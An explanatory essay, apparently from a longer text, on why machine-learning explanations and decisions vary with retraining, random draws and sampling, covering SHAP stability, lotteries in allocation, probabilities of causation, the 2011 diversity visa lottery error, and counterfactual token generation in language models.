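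Less detailed explanations can also be more stable. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) trained six designs of neural network to plan delivery routes for 50 customers, using four seeds for each design. Networks of the same design agreed only about half the time on which location mattered most to a decision. This is far better than chance, but not good enough for someone who wants to know why the van went to one customer first.

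Afifi then grouped the inputs into four families, such as time windows and vehicle capacity. For one type of design, two networks agreed on the most important family 95–99% of the time. For the other types, agreement ranged from 63% to 89%. It was lowest for graph-based networks that had to learn the delivery constraints and whose decisions depended more on the changing state of the route.

A lender could similarly group income and the debt-to-income ratio under "ability to repay". That reason might stay the same after retraining even if both features move in the ranking, but it would tell Alice less about what to change.

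### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that trains several models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the reversal rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because resampling reduces only the explainer's error.

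The number of models needed depends on the gap $\Delta$ between two features' average importance and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap from model to model. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, one needs about

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is a third of the standard deviation, 25 are enough. For the least stable breast cancer pair, where it is 0.15 of the standard deviation, the formula gives about 120.

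The paper reports that this pair still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models and never did with 50. The last result is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models and so only one possible average of 50. The formula behind the estimate of 120 gives a 14% chance of a wrong order with 50 models.

The method's drawback is that it can leave features tied. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value, and training more models will not put them in order. The ranking is then stable but incomplete. In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie can therefore mean that the features matter equally or that the lender trained too few models to separate them.

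*RoSHAP* also combines explanations from many models, but retrains each one on a random resample of the data instead of changing only the seed. It scores each feature by

$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

where $P_0$ is the share of models in which the feature has no importance at all, $m$ its median importance in the others, and $s$ the standard deviation across models. A feature scores highly if models use it often, strongly and to a similar extent. In a simulation with 10 real signals among 1,000 features, a single SHAP explanation placed four of them in its top 12 and gave no importance to the strongest. The combined score from 1,000 resamples placed eight in the top 12.

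### Faithful to which model?

The main reply to this evidence is that each explanation can be faithful to its own model. Brunet and colleagues themselves note that an accurate explanation ought to change when the model does. In the example with two features, models A and B give different weights to income, so an explanation that was the same for both would be wrong about at least one. The variation comes from training, because the data and the recipe didn't determine how much weight income would get.

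This defence of faithfulness is correct, so disagreement between explanations after retraining is no evidence that the explainer has failed, provided that its own sampling error is small. But an explanation can accurately describe why the model in use made a prediction even if that reason does not hold in the world.

Leif Hancox-Li makes a similar distinction in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (2020), arguing that robust explanations are desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world. If we only want to know how one model works, an explanation that changes with the model is working as it should.

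The examples in *RoSHAP* show why the purpose of an explanation matters. One concerns 72 leukaemia patients and 7,129 measurements of gene activity. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified their test patients perfectly, but SHAP's top three genes differed for each model. A laboratory choosing genes for expensive follow-up experiments wants to know about the disease, so it should look for genes that matter across many models. In a simulated example, SHAP gave the strongest signal no importance. That explanation was a bad guide to the data, but it may have accurately described a model that didn't use that feature.

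In another example, models retrained on different samples classify a photograph of a ship. The most important patch is on the water in one run and on the ship in another, while the combined map highlights the ship. The first model might therefore fail on a ship in dry dock, but the combined map would hide this from someone deciding whether to deploy it.

An average over models therefore doesn't generally describe the deployed one. In the two-feature example, it would give income and the ratio equal weight, which is true of neither model A nor model B. The error would be much larger if the deployed model used only the ratio and half of the alternatives used only income, because the average would then give income half the credit for a score that income could not affect.

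Caraker and colleagues accept that their average describes what a class of models tends to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. But they suggest using the average to tell applicants why a lender refused them. That seems wrong, because an applicant is asking about the model that scored her. The average would be better as a supplement, to show whether the main reason for her refusal depended on the seed.

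The same confusion affects their claim that the result of a discrimination audit can come down to chance. In their example, a feature such as postcode, which can stand in for race, may rank above or below income depending on the seed. Two auditors who each retrain the model could reach opposite conclusions. But if both use the same data and an exact explainer on the deployed model, they will get the same ranking. The audit is then sound for that model, and the lender has to repeat it after the next retraining.

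A lender can avoid the mismatch by using the average of the models to make its decisions. Shapley values are linear, so for one applicant and fixed background data,

$$\phi_i\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m\Bigr)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m).$$

The average of the models' explanations is then the exact explanation of the averaged model. This holds for signed attributions on the same output scale, but not for the DASH average, which discards the signs and combines attributions from many people. Brunet and colleagues cite a related proposal by Black, Leino and Fredrikson to combine models so that both predictions and explanations are more consistent. A lender using the averaged model would have to run every model for each application, but the reasons it gave would depend much less on any one seed.

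### Advice that fails after retraining

Some explanations tell a refused applicant what to change to be accepted, which researchers call *recourse*. This advice is a prediction about a future application, and the lender may be using another model by the time the applicant has followed it. The advice can therefore be wrong even if the explanation is faithful to its own model.

Suppose Alice's lender uses model B and accepts scores of at least −0.67. Her score is −1, so she is 0.33 short. Model B gives the debt-to-income ratio a weight of 0.55, so the lender tells her to pay off enough debt to improve her ratio by 0.6 standard deviations. She does so, which would have been exactly enough under model B, but the lender has meanwhile retrained and now uses model A, which gives the ratio a weight of only 0.45. Her new score is −0.73, and the lender refuses her again.

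In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2022), Emily Black, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson retrained neural networks with new starting weights, or after removing a single training example. They found that changes to an input that would have reversed the original network's decision often failed to reverse the retrained network's decision.

Both models would have accepted Alice if the lender had asked for a larger change, an improvement of 0.74 standard deviations in her ratio. But Black, Wang and Fredrikson found that asking for a larger change is unreliable for deep networks, because the boundary between acceptance and refusal can bend, so a point farther from the original application may be no safer. Advice was more likely to remain valid after retraining when it led to a point where the network was confident and its output changed slowly in every direction, and their method searches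 for such points. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks with Probabilistic Guarantees*, use similar information to bound the chance that advice will fail, under assumptions about how much retraining changes the model.

Advice that is more likely to remain valid after retraining may demand more of applicants, who then bear the burden of the lender's freedom to retrain. Brunet and colleagues point out that explanations may be of little use without some guarantee of how long a model will remain in service. A lender could provide that guarantee by keeping the old model for a fixed period and accepting anyone who had followed advice based on it, even if the new model would refuse them.

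## Decisions that include a random draw

So far, the model's score alone has decided Alice's application. Some procedures add a random draw after the score, so two people with identical details can get different decisions from the same model.

### Coin flips for equal error rates

One purpose of such a draw is to make a model's mistakes equally common in different groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called *equalized odds*:

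$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y]=\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Here $A$ is the person's group, $Y$ is 1 for people who would repay, and $\hat Y$ is 1 if the lender grants the loan. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan, and the same must hold among people who would default.

Giving each group its own score threshold is often not enough, because the fairness standard requires two rates to match across groups, and each group has only one threshold to adjust. If the model predicts better for one group, there may be no pair of thresholds that makes both rates match, except by accepting everyone or nobody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two thresholds within a group.

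Suppose that in the first group a strict threshold accepts 60% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, while a lenient one accepts 90% and 40%. Choosing between the thresholds with a fair coin gives rates of 75% and 25%. If a single threshold gives those same rates in the second group, the two groups have equal rates. In the first group, everyone above the strict threshold gets a loan, everyone below the lenient one is refused, and those in between have a 50% chance of a loan.

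The coin makes decisions about the first group less accurate than they could be. A single threshold might have accepted 80% of that group's good payers while still accepting 25% of its defaulters. Under equalized odds, the group that the model predicts worst limits how well the lender can do overall. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for every group. They also define a weaker standard, *equal opportunity*, which covers only people who would repay and normally needs no coin.

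*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that everyone between the thresholds has the same odds whatever their score, while two people with nearly equal scores on either side of a threshold have very different odds. This also affects explanations. A slightly higher income does not change the odds for an applicant midway between the thresholds, so a method that measures small changes would give income no importance. Because the thresholds differ between groups, a faithful explanation may also have to list the applicant's group among the reasons.

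### Lotteries for scarce goods

Schools have used lotteries to choose among applicants, and hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that algorithms should often use lotteries too. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a fairness-based reason for a particular person to receive a good. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, which would give one a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%. If the hospital always chooses the patient with the better odds, the second patient has no chance of getting the kidney despite an almost equal claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give both patients a chance of getting it.

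The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger, the second patient should have no chance of getting it. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the strongest 125 would get places outright, and the next 250 would enter a draw for the remaining 125.

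They tested this on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, aiming to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When they chose the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those chosen did stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered this share by only 0.8 percentage points. Another version weighted each person's chance by how many of 11 retrained models put them in the top quarter. With random forests, it assigned 32% of the places by lot, and the share fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. The drop is small because the models can barely distinguish between people near the cut-off.

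Lotteries also help when many organizations rely on similar models. If four lenders use the same model and threshold, a person just below the threshold gets four refusals. If each lender instead gives her an independent even chance, the probability of four refusals is 1 in 16. In one of the simulations by Jain and colleagues, a lottery that lowered expected benefit by 2% led to a reduction of more than 20% in the share of people whom every organization rejected. This works only if the draws are independent. If all four lenders bought software that generated the same random number for the same person, they would all make the same decision about her.

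Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals. Loans seem to fall between criminal justice and kidney allocation. A lender can often fund everyone it expects will repay, so the argument from scarcity is weaker than for kidneys, but the argument about repeated refusals still applies.

### Is a random refusal arbitrary?

A refused applicant might reply that a lender should have a reason for denying her something important. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, answer that the lender can have a reason for holding the lottery, such as a view about fairness. If she complains that a lottery doesn't serve the lender's own aims well, they argue that she has no right to a lender that pursues its aims efficiently, unless it promised to use particular criteria. They also reject the appeal to treating like cases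 alike, because whether two applicants are alike depends on the purpose of the selection, and a lender that treats equally good risks differently is only being inefficient.

They do object to excluding the same person from many opportunities, whether or not the model has good grounds for it. They recommend *random classifier ensembles*, an earlier proposal in which a lender trains several good models and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose one model wrongly rejects only Alice out of 1,000 applicants, and another wrongly rejects only Juan. Using either model everywhere would shut out Alice or Juan completely, while choosing between the models at random gives both applicants a chance.

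This kind of draw is easier to explain than a coin flip. Creel and Hellman point out that each person is selected for a reason, because some model rated her highly. Refusals also have a reason, so a lender that records which model it drew can explain to Alice exactly how that model reached its decision. It would also have to tell her that another model might have accepted her.

Even if their argument shows that a random refusal doesn't necessarily wrong Alice, a reason the lender gives for the refusal could still be false.

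### Would a higher income have saved her?

Suppose the lender's program refuses Alice with probability 0.7 at her current income, but would refuse her with probability 0.4 if her income were higher. The program refuses her. What is the probability that it would have accepted her if her income had been higher?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the *probability of necessity* (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here the supposed cause is Alice's present income and the outcome is that she was refused. PN depends on how the draw in the imagined case relates to the actual draw.

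The program might draw one number $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and refuse her if $u$ is below her probability of refusal. We can then compare the same draw with both thresholds. Her refusal shows that $u$ was below 0.7, and the higher income would have saved her if $u$ was at least 0.4. The probability is

$$\frac{0.7-0.4}{0.7}\approx 0.43.$$

If the changed application would have received a fresh, independent draw, her actual refusal does not affect the probability that she would have been accepted, which is $1-0.4$, or 60%.

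A less natural program gives the highest possible answer. It refuses Alice at her actual income when $u$ is below 0.7, but would refuse her at the higher income when $u$ is at least 0.6. The probabilities of refusal are still 0.7 and 0.4, but every refusal with $u$ below 0.6 would have become an acceptance at the higher income, so the answer is $0.6/0.7\approx0.86$.

The table shows how often each combination of outcomes would occur.

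| How the draws are related | Refused either way | Saved by higher income | Refused only with higher income | Accepted either way | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Independent draws | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Opposed thresholds | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 86% |

If $q$ is the number in the fourth column, the probability of necessity is $(0.3+q)/0.7$. Running the program a million times on each version of the application would confirm the 0.7 and 0.4 but not reveal $q$, because each run shows the result for only one version. More computation removes sampling error from LIME and SHAP, but it can't narrow the range of possible values for the probability of necessity.

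### The general bounds

Tian and Pearl derived the range for any cause and outcome. Write $x$ for the cause and $y$ for the outcome, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence. $P(y_{x'})$ is the probability of the outcome if one removed the cause by intervention, as in an experiment. Then

$$\max\left\{0,\frac{P(y)-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right\}\le \mathrm{PN}\le\min\left\{1,\frac{P(y'_{x'})-P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right\}.$$

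These bounds combine experimental results with records of what people chose to do. In an invented example, 16 of 1,000 people assigned to take a drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 assigned not to. From the experiment alone, one might estimate that the drug was necessary for only $2/16$, or 12.5%, of the deaths among those who took it. But when people chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who didn't. The lower bound is then $(0.015-0.014)/0.001=1$, so everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. The experiment alone was misleading because the patients who were going to die anyway had avoided the drug.

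An auditor with only a lender's past records could face the same difficulty, since people with high incomes differ from others in many ways. Running the program on Alice's application with only the income changed avoids it. The bounds then simplify to

$$\frac{\max\{0,\,P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')\}}{P(y\mid x)}\le \mathrm{PN}\le\frac{\min\{P(y\mid x),\,P(y'\mid x')\}}{P(y\mid x)},$$

which gives 43% and 86% for Alice. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. If a higher income can never turn an acceptance into a refusal, a condition called *monotonicity*, the lower bound is the exact answer. Most people would expect a lender's program to have this property, but the output probabilities can't show whether it does.

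The difference could matter in a dispute. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often treated a cause as "more probable than not" if it at least doubles the risk. Alice's present income multiplies her risk of refusal by only 1.75. With a shared draw, her income was probably not necessary for the refusal, but with independent draws it probably was.

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) later extended the bounds to outcomes with more than two values, as when a lender can also offer a smaller loan. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by using partial knowledge of the causal structure. In Alice's case, it would help to know how the program uses its random numbers.

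### What a logged seed settles

A lender that has kept the seed and the code can replay the decision. Suppose the replay shows that Alice's draw was 0.35, and that the program refuses anyone whose draw is below their probability of refusal. Since 0.35 is below both 0.7 and 0.4, this program would have refused her even with the higher income. Knowing the draw therefore reduces the probability that the higher income would have changed the decision from 43% to zero.

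But the programmer could just as well have written the program to refuse anyone whose draw is at least one minus their probability of refusal. The cut-off is then 0.3 for Alice with her actual income and 0.6 with the higher one. With a draw of 0.35, she is refused on her actual income but would be accepted on the higher one, so the answer is now yes. Both programs refuse each version of Alice with the same probability, and in both a higher income can only help. They also have the same probability of necessity before the draw is known. But for this draw, they support opposite claims about why she was refused.

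Other details of the code can have the same effect. If the program sorts applicants by income before drawing a number for each, a higher income changes Alice's place in the order and gives her a different number. If it computes her seed from the contents of her application, changing her income by one dollar gives her an unrelated number. Someone who tried slightly different incomes would see a mix of acceptances and refusals with no pattern.

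TreeSHAP without background data had a similar weakness, because its explanations could differ for two trees that always give the same output. Here the explanation does describe what the program would have done, but it can depend on an arbitrary programming detail.

A lender can avoid some of this by drawing one number for each applicant, fixing it independently of the application's contents, and using a rule in which a better score never hurts. This rules out the 60% and 86% cases. The lender still has to choose between the two mirror-image rules, and should do so before making any draws. Otherwise it could look at Alice's draw and pick whichever rule gave the more convenient explanation.

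The replay also works only if we can hold the draw fixed. Tian and Pearl assume that probabilities express ignorance about conditions that are fixed but unknown, and they give quantum mechanics as the clearest exception. A pseudo-random seed fits their assumption well. But if a program took a fresh number from a quantum device for each application, there might be no fact about what number it would have produced if Alice had been different, and 60% could be the most precise answer possible.

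Alice's case needs only one draw. A language model makes a new draw for every word or part of a word, so a single change can alter all the draws that follow.

### Explaining the chance or the outcome

Attributing the *probability* of refusal avoids these problems. Alice's chance of refusal is 0.7 at her present income and 0.4 at the higher income, so her present income contributes 0.3. This contribution is the same for every draw and every way of writing the rule.

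An attribution of the *outcome* has to include the draw. We can code refusal as 1 and acceptance as 0, and treat the draw as a second feature in the Shapley calculation. The baseline is a higher income and an unknown draw, which gives an expected outcome of 0.4. Her present income and the actual draw of 0.35 give an outcome of 1, so the difference to divide between income and the draw is 0.6.

Under the first rule, adding the actual draw first raises the value from 0.4 to 1, because the program would refuse her even with the higher income, and her present income then adds nothing. Adding her present income first raises the value by 0.3, so income's average contribution is 0.15 and the draw's is 0.45. Under the mirror-image rule, adding the draw first lowers the value from 0.4 to 0, and her present income then raises it to 1. Income's average contribution is then 0.65 and the draw's is −0.05.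 The first explanation attributes the refusal mostly to the draw and the second attributes it to her income, although her chances were the same under both rules.

An attribution of the probability therefore doesn't justify telling Alice "We refused you because of your income", which is a claim about the outcome. It would be accurate to tell her that she had a 70% chance of refusal, that a higher income would have reduced it to 40%, and that a random draw then produced the refusal.

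An attribution of the probability can still serve the three purposes that Creel and Hellman list for explanations in lending: exposing forbidden grounds such as race, showing applicants what they could improve, and letting them correct false data. But an applicant can't learn from it whether she would have got this particular loan, and the legal duties discussed later may require a reason for the refusal itself.

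### Making the draw checkable

Alice also needs some assurance that the draw was honest. If a program accepts an application with 1% probability, a corrupt acceptance looks the same as a lucky one. A dishonest lender could rerun the program until it got the result it wanted, and publishing the code would not expose this.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose to prevent it with *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It is a short code computed from a file, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed. For a lender, a version of their scheme could work as follows:

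1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes commitments to its program and to a secret random number.
2. After applications close, a public source, such as a ceremony with dice, supplies a second random number.
3. The program combines the two numbers with a fixed identifier for each applicant to produce that applicant's seed.
4. The lender opens the commitments for an auditor, who repeats the draws and checks the results.

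The lender can't choose its secret number to favour anyone, because it doesn't yet know the public one. The fixed identifier stops it from reordering applicants to give someone a better draw. If the program has to stay secret, the lender can publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed program and data produce the announced result but reveals neither.

The choice of identifier also affects the causal question. For a visa lottery, Kroll and colleagues suggest using a code computed from the whole application. This is harmless if the application's contents don't affect anyone's odds. For Alice's loan, such a code would make the draw change with her income, raising the probability of necessity from 43% to about 60%. An identifier that doesn't depend on her income, such as an application number assigned in advance, would keep the draw the same when her income changes.

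### The visa lottery of 2011

Kroll and colleagues use the United States diversity visa lottery as their example. Each year it offers 50,000 visas to people from countries that send few immigrants, and the law requires a strictly random order. Some people suspect the government of favouring certain entrants, which can put winners at risk of reprisals at home. Winners therefore need a way to show others that they were chosen by chance.

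The State Department received almost 15 million entries for the 2012 Diversity Visa programme and posted the results on 1 May 2011. It closed the website four days later, after complaints that nearly all the winners had entered on the first two days of the 30-day entry period. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen the results. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) declared the results void because they were not a "fair, random selection".

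The cause was a new program that was supposed to put the entries in random order. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, wrote in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) that "it didn't randomize". The program took the entries in the order the computer had stored them, so 98% of the winners came from the first two days. The other 2% had entered later, but the computer had stored their entries in gaps left earlier on its hard drives. The court upheld the decision to hold a second lottery, in which most of the people who had sued did not win.

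The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the department had replaced software it had used successfully for years. Tests of the new program checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, so nobody had adequately tested whether the order was random.

The official explanation of the first results, that chance had picked the winners, was therefore false. Someone who entered in the last week of October had lost mainly because of the date. Rerunning the program with a different seed would probably have exposed the error, because the program would have picked the same winners. Such agreement between runs would have been evidence of failure here, although it is usually reassuring in an explainer.

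Commitments alone would not have prevented the mistake. They can prove that the department ran the program it committed to, but that program was faulty. An auditor would also have had to check that the code did what the law required.

A correct and honest draw can still apply unfair odds. In a reply to Kroll and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) argues that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often has causes outside the code. An auditor could confirm that Alice faced a 70% chance of refusal and that nobody tampered with her draw, but would need other evidence to judge whether 70% was fair.

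## Language models that sample their answers and their reasons

A lender could also ask a language model to assess Alice's application and give reasons. The model writes both the decision and the reasons one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token by a random draw, so both can change from run to run.

### How a model picks a token

At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

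$$p_t=\frac{e^{\ell_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s/\tau}},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\tau$ is a setting called the *temperature*. The software draws one token at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that ends the answer.

Suppose at a temperature of 1, the next word about Alice is "refuse" with probability 0.7 and "approve" with probability 0.3. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "refuse" to 0.84, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.60. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Beckers (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that different settings effectively make different models. An explanation of Alice's chances at one temperature can therefore be wrong at another.

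### Variation at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. The differences start with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

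Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies changes in *batch size* as the main cause of the variation that remains when a model's answers are not randomly sampled. Batch size is the number of requests that the server processes together, and it affects the order of the additions. It depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but repeating one large multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

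The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences arose later.

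The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this *batch-invariant* code, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the code ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). But in one of the paper's tests, a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every request in the batch and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers mostly keep deterministic answers for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the slowdown by padding batches so that the calculations always have the same shape, and reports 15–324% more output than batch-invariant code.

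Servers usually save their calculations for the earlier part of a conversation and reuse them, and this reuse, like batch size, can change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns, processing one request at a time at temperature zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With reuse, one model's output differed from the freshly calculated version in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were stored in four bits instead of 16. On a set of school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

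A logged seed is not enough to replay a language model's decision, because it controls the sampling but not the numerical differences between servers (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The lender would also need deterministic serving software, or a record of the batch and the saved calculations. *Vosti* (2026) adds that consistent arithmetic can't help if the rest of the system supplies different inputs.

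At temperature zero, a rounding error can change the next token only if the two leading candidates are nearly tied. An accurate account of the probabilities would show the near-tie, so the variation doesn't make that account false. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences in the early tokens can lead a model to entirely different reasoning. Alice's letter could then give different reasons because other customers were using the server at the same moment.

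### Writing the randomness down

To ask what the model would have written about a different application, one has to decide what happens to the random draws. The *Gumbel-max* construction separates them from the rest of the calculation. It gives every token $t$ its own random number $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of

$$\log p_t+g_t,\qquad g_t=-\log(-\log u_t).$$

The noise $g_t$ follows the *Gumbel distribution*. Once we know the noise, the choice of token is a fixed function of the probabilities.

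This gives each token the right probability. With $e_t=-\log u_t$, the value above equals $-\log(e_t/p_t)$, so the chosen token is the one with the smallest $e_t/p_t$. These ratios behave like finishing times in a race where token $t$ finishes at an average rate of $p_t$. The chance that token $t$ finishes first is its share of the total rate, and this share equals $p_t$ because the rates sum to 1.

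Suppose the draws for Alice are 0.5 for "refuse" and 0.6 for "approve". At her present income, the ratios are $0.69/0.7=0.99$ for "refuse" and $0.51/0.3=1.70$ for "approve", so the model refuses her. If a higher income lowered the probability of "refuse" to 0.4, the same draws would give ratios of 1.73 and 0.85, and the model would approve her. Among all draws that lead to a refusal at her present income, the higher income would get her approved 43% of the time, the same as when the lending program used one shared draw.

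Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues apply this to whole texts in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). Their software saves the state of the random-number generator at every token. To find out what would have followed a different word, they replace the word and generate the rest of the text with the saved noise. Restarting from the original seed would match the random draws to the wrong places in the text.

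Their example is a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. The story soon changed when the model used new noise. It stayed the same for longer with the saved noise, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Because the noise was the same, the name change caused this different ending. In a test with 4,000 altered answers, texts that reused the noise were closer to the originals than texts with new noise.

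Chatzi and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to invent census records, and then changed each person's sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original records didn't show this, because men and women had the same median income. Sampling with new noise could also have revealed the average effect of the change. Reusing the noise adds a comparison for each individual, but that comparison depends on the choice of sampler.

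### Recovering noise that nobody saved

The noise used to generate an existing text is usually lost. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) replace it by randomly drawing, for each token, noise values that would have made the model choose that token. Many sets of values fit the same text, so the method produces a range of possible counterfactuals.

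They used it to look for side effects of modifying a model. One modification was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris without affecting other subjects. But this edit and a similar one about koalas, the most precise of the modifications tested, changed about 10–15% of the text in continuations of random Wikipedia sentences.

The Louvre edit was also incomplete. Of 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit, and the rest still said Paris. The edit also changed some unrelated details. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Sampling with new noise could have produced such differences without any edit, so holding the noise fixed makes them better evidence that the edit had side effects.

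### Other samplers give other counterfactuals

The Gumbel-max construction is one way to draw tokens with the right probabilities. Another common method, *inverse transform sampling*, lists the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a segment of the line from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number.

Suppose a model gives the main reason for Alice's refusal as "income" with probability 0.4, "savings" with 0.4 and "debts" with 0.2. If she had no debts, the probabilities would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Her letter gives "savings" as the reason. Would it have given "income" if she had had no debts?

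- With Gumbel-max, it never would, because income and savings became more likely by the same factor.
- With inverse transform sampling and income first in the list, "savings" covers the numbers from 0.4 to 0.8. Without debts, those from 0.4 to 0.5 would give "income", so the answer is yes in 25% of cases.
- With savings first in the list, it never would.
- With a fresh draw, it would in 50% of cases.

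As with the lending program, reruns can't show which answer is right, because all four assign the same probabilities. The order of the token list affects the answer, even though that order has no meaning.

Gumbel-max avoids this through *counterfactual stability*, which means the token can change only to one whose probability has risen by a larger factor than the original token's. Ravfogel and colleagues also show that Gumbel noise is the only choice if each token's score is a fixed part plus independent noise from one common distribution. They take this assumption from a 1920s theory of human choice and acknowledge that other samplers can be stable too. When Chatzi and colleagues tried inverse transform sampling, reusing the noise still kept texts closer to the originals than new noise did, but less so than with Gumbel-max.

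Beckers objects that a preference for similar outputs doesn't belong in a general account of counterfactuals. Explaining an output often means finding a small change to the input that would produce a very different answer, and a method that favours the original answer makes such changes harder to find. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel-max always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual. This is useful for other purposes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for instance, uses recovered noise to control how closely a new version of a student's text resembles the original.

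Beckers proposes running the model again on the changed prompt. Anyone with access to the model can do this, whereas replaying the noise requires control of the sampler, which most commercial providers don't offer. Rerunning the model also seems better for explaining what it tends to do. Replaying the noise is worthwhile when the dispute is about one particular answer and the provider saved the noise it used to generate that answer. If someone infers the noise later, or assumes a sampler that the provider didn't use, the result describes a hypothetical program.

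### One chain of reasoning among many

Before answering, many models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning that looks like an explanation of the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is not enough to show what caused a decision, because the model could have written many others.

They measure the effect of a sentence by *resampling*. They keep the text up to that sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the outcomes when the sentence is present with those when the model writes something different in its place. Suppose Alice's chain includes the sentence "Her savings are low for this loan". If the model refuses her in 80 of 100 continuations with that sentence and 65 of 100 with a different one, the sentence raises the risk of refusal by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about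 six points.

For decisions with several possible outcomes, they use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of outcome $a$ without the sentence and $Q(a)$ its share with the sentence. The divergence is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In Alice's case, it is 0.061.

A model may return to an idea after someone removes it. If the next sentence also mentions Alice's low savings, deleting the first mention will seem to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it reappears and count how many removals it takes before it stays out. They then measure the idea's effect using only continuations in which it never returns.

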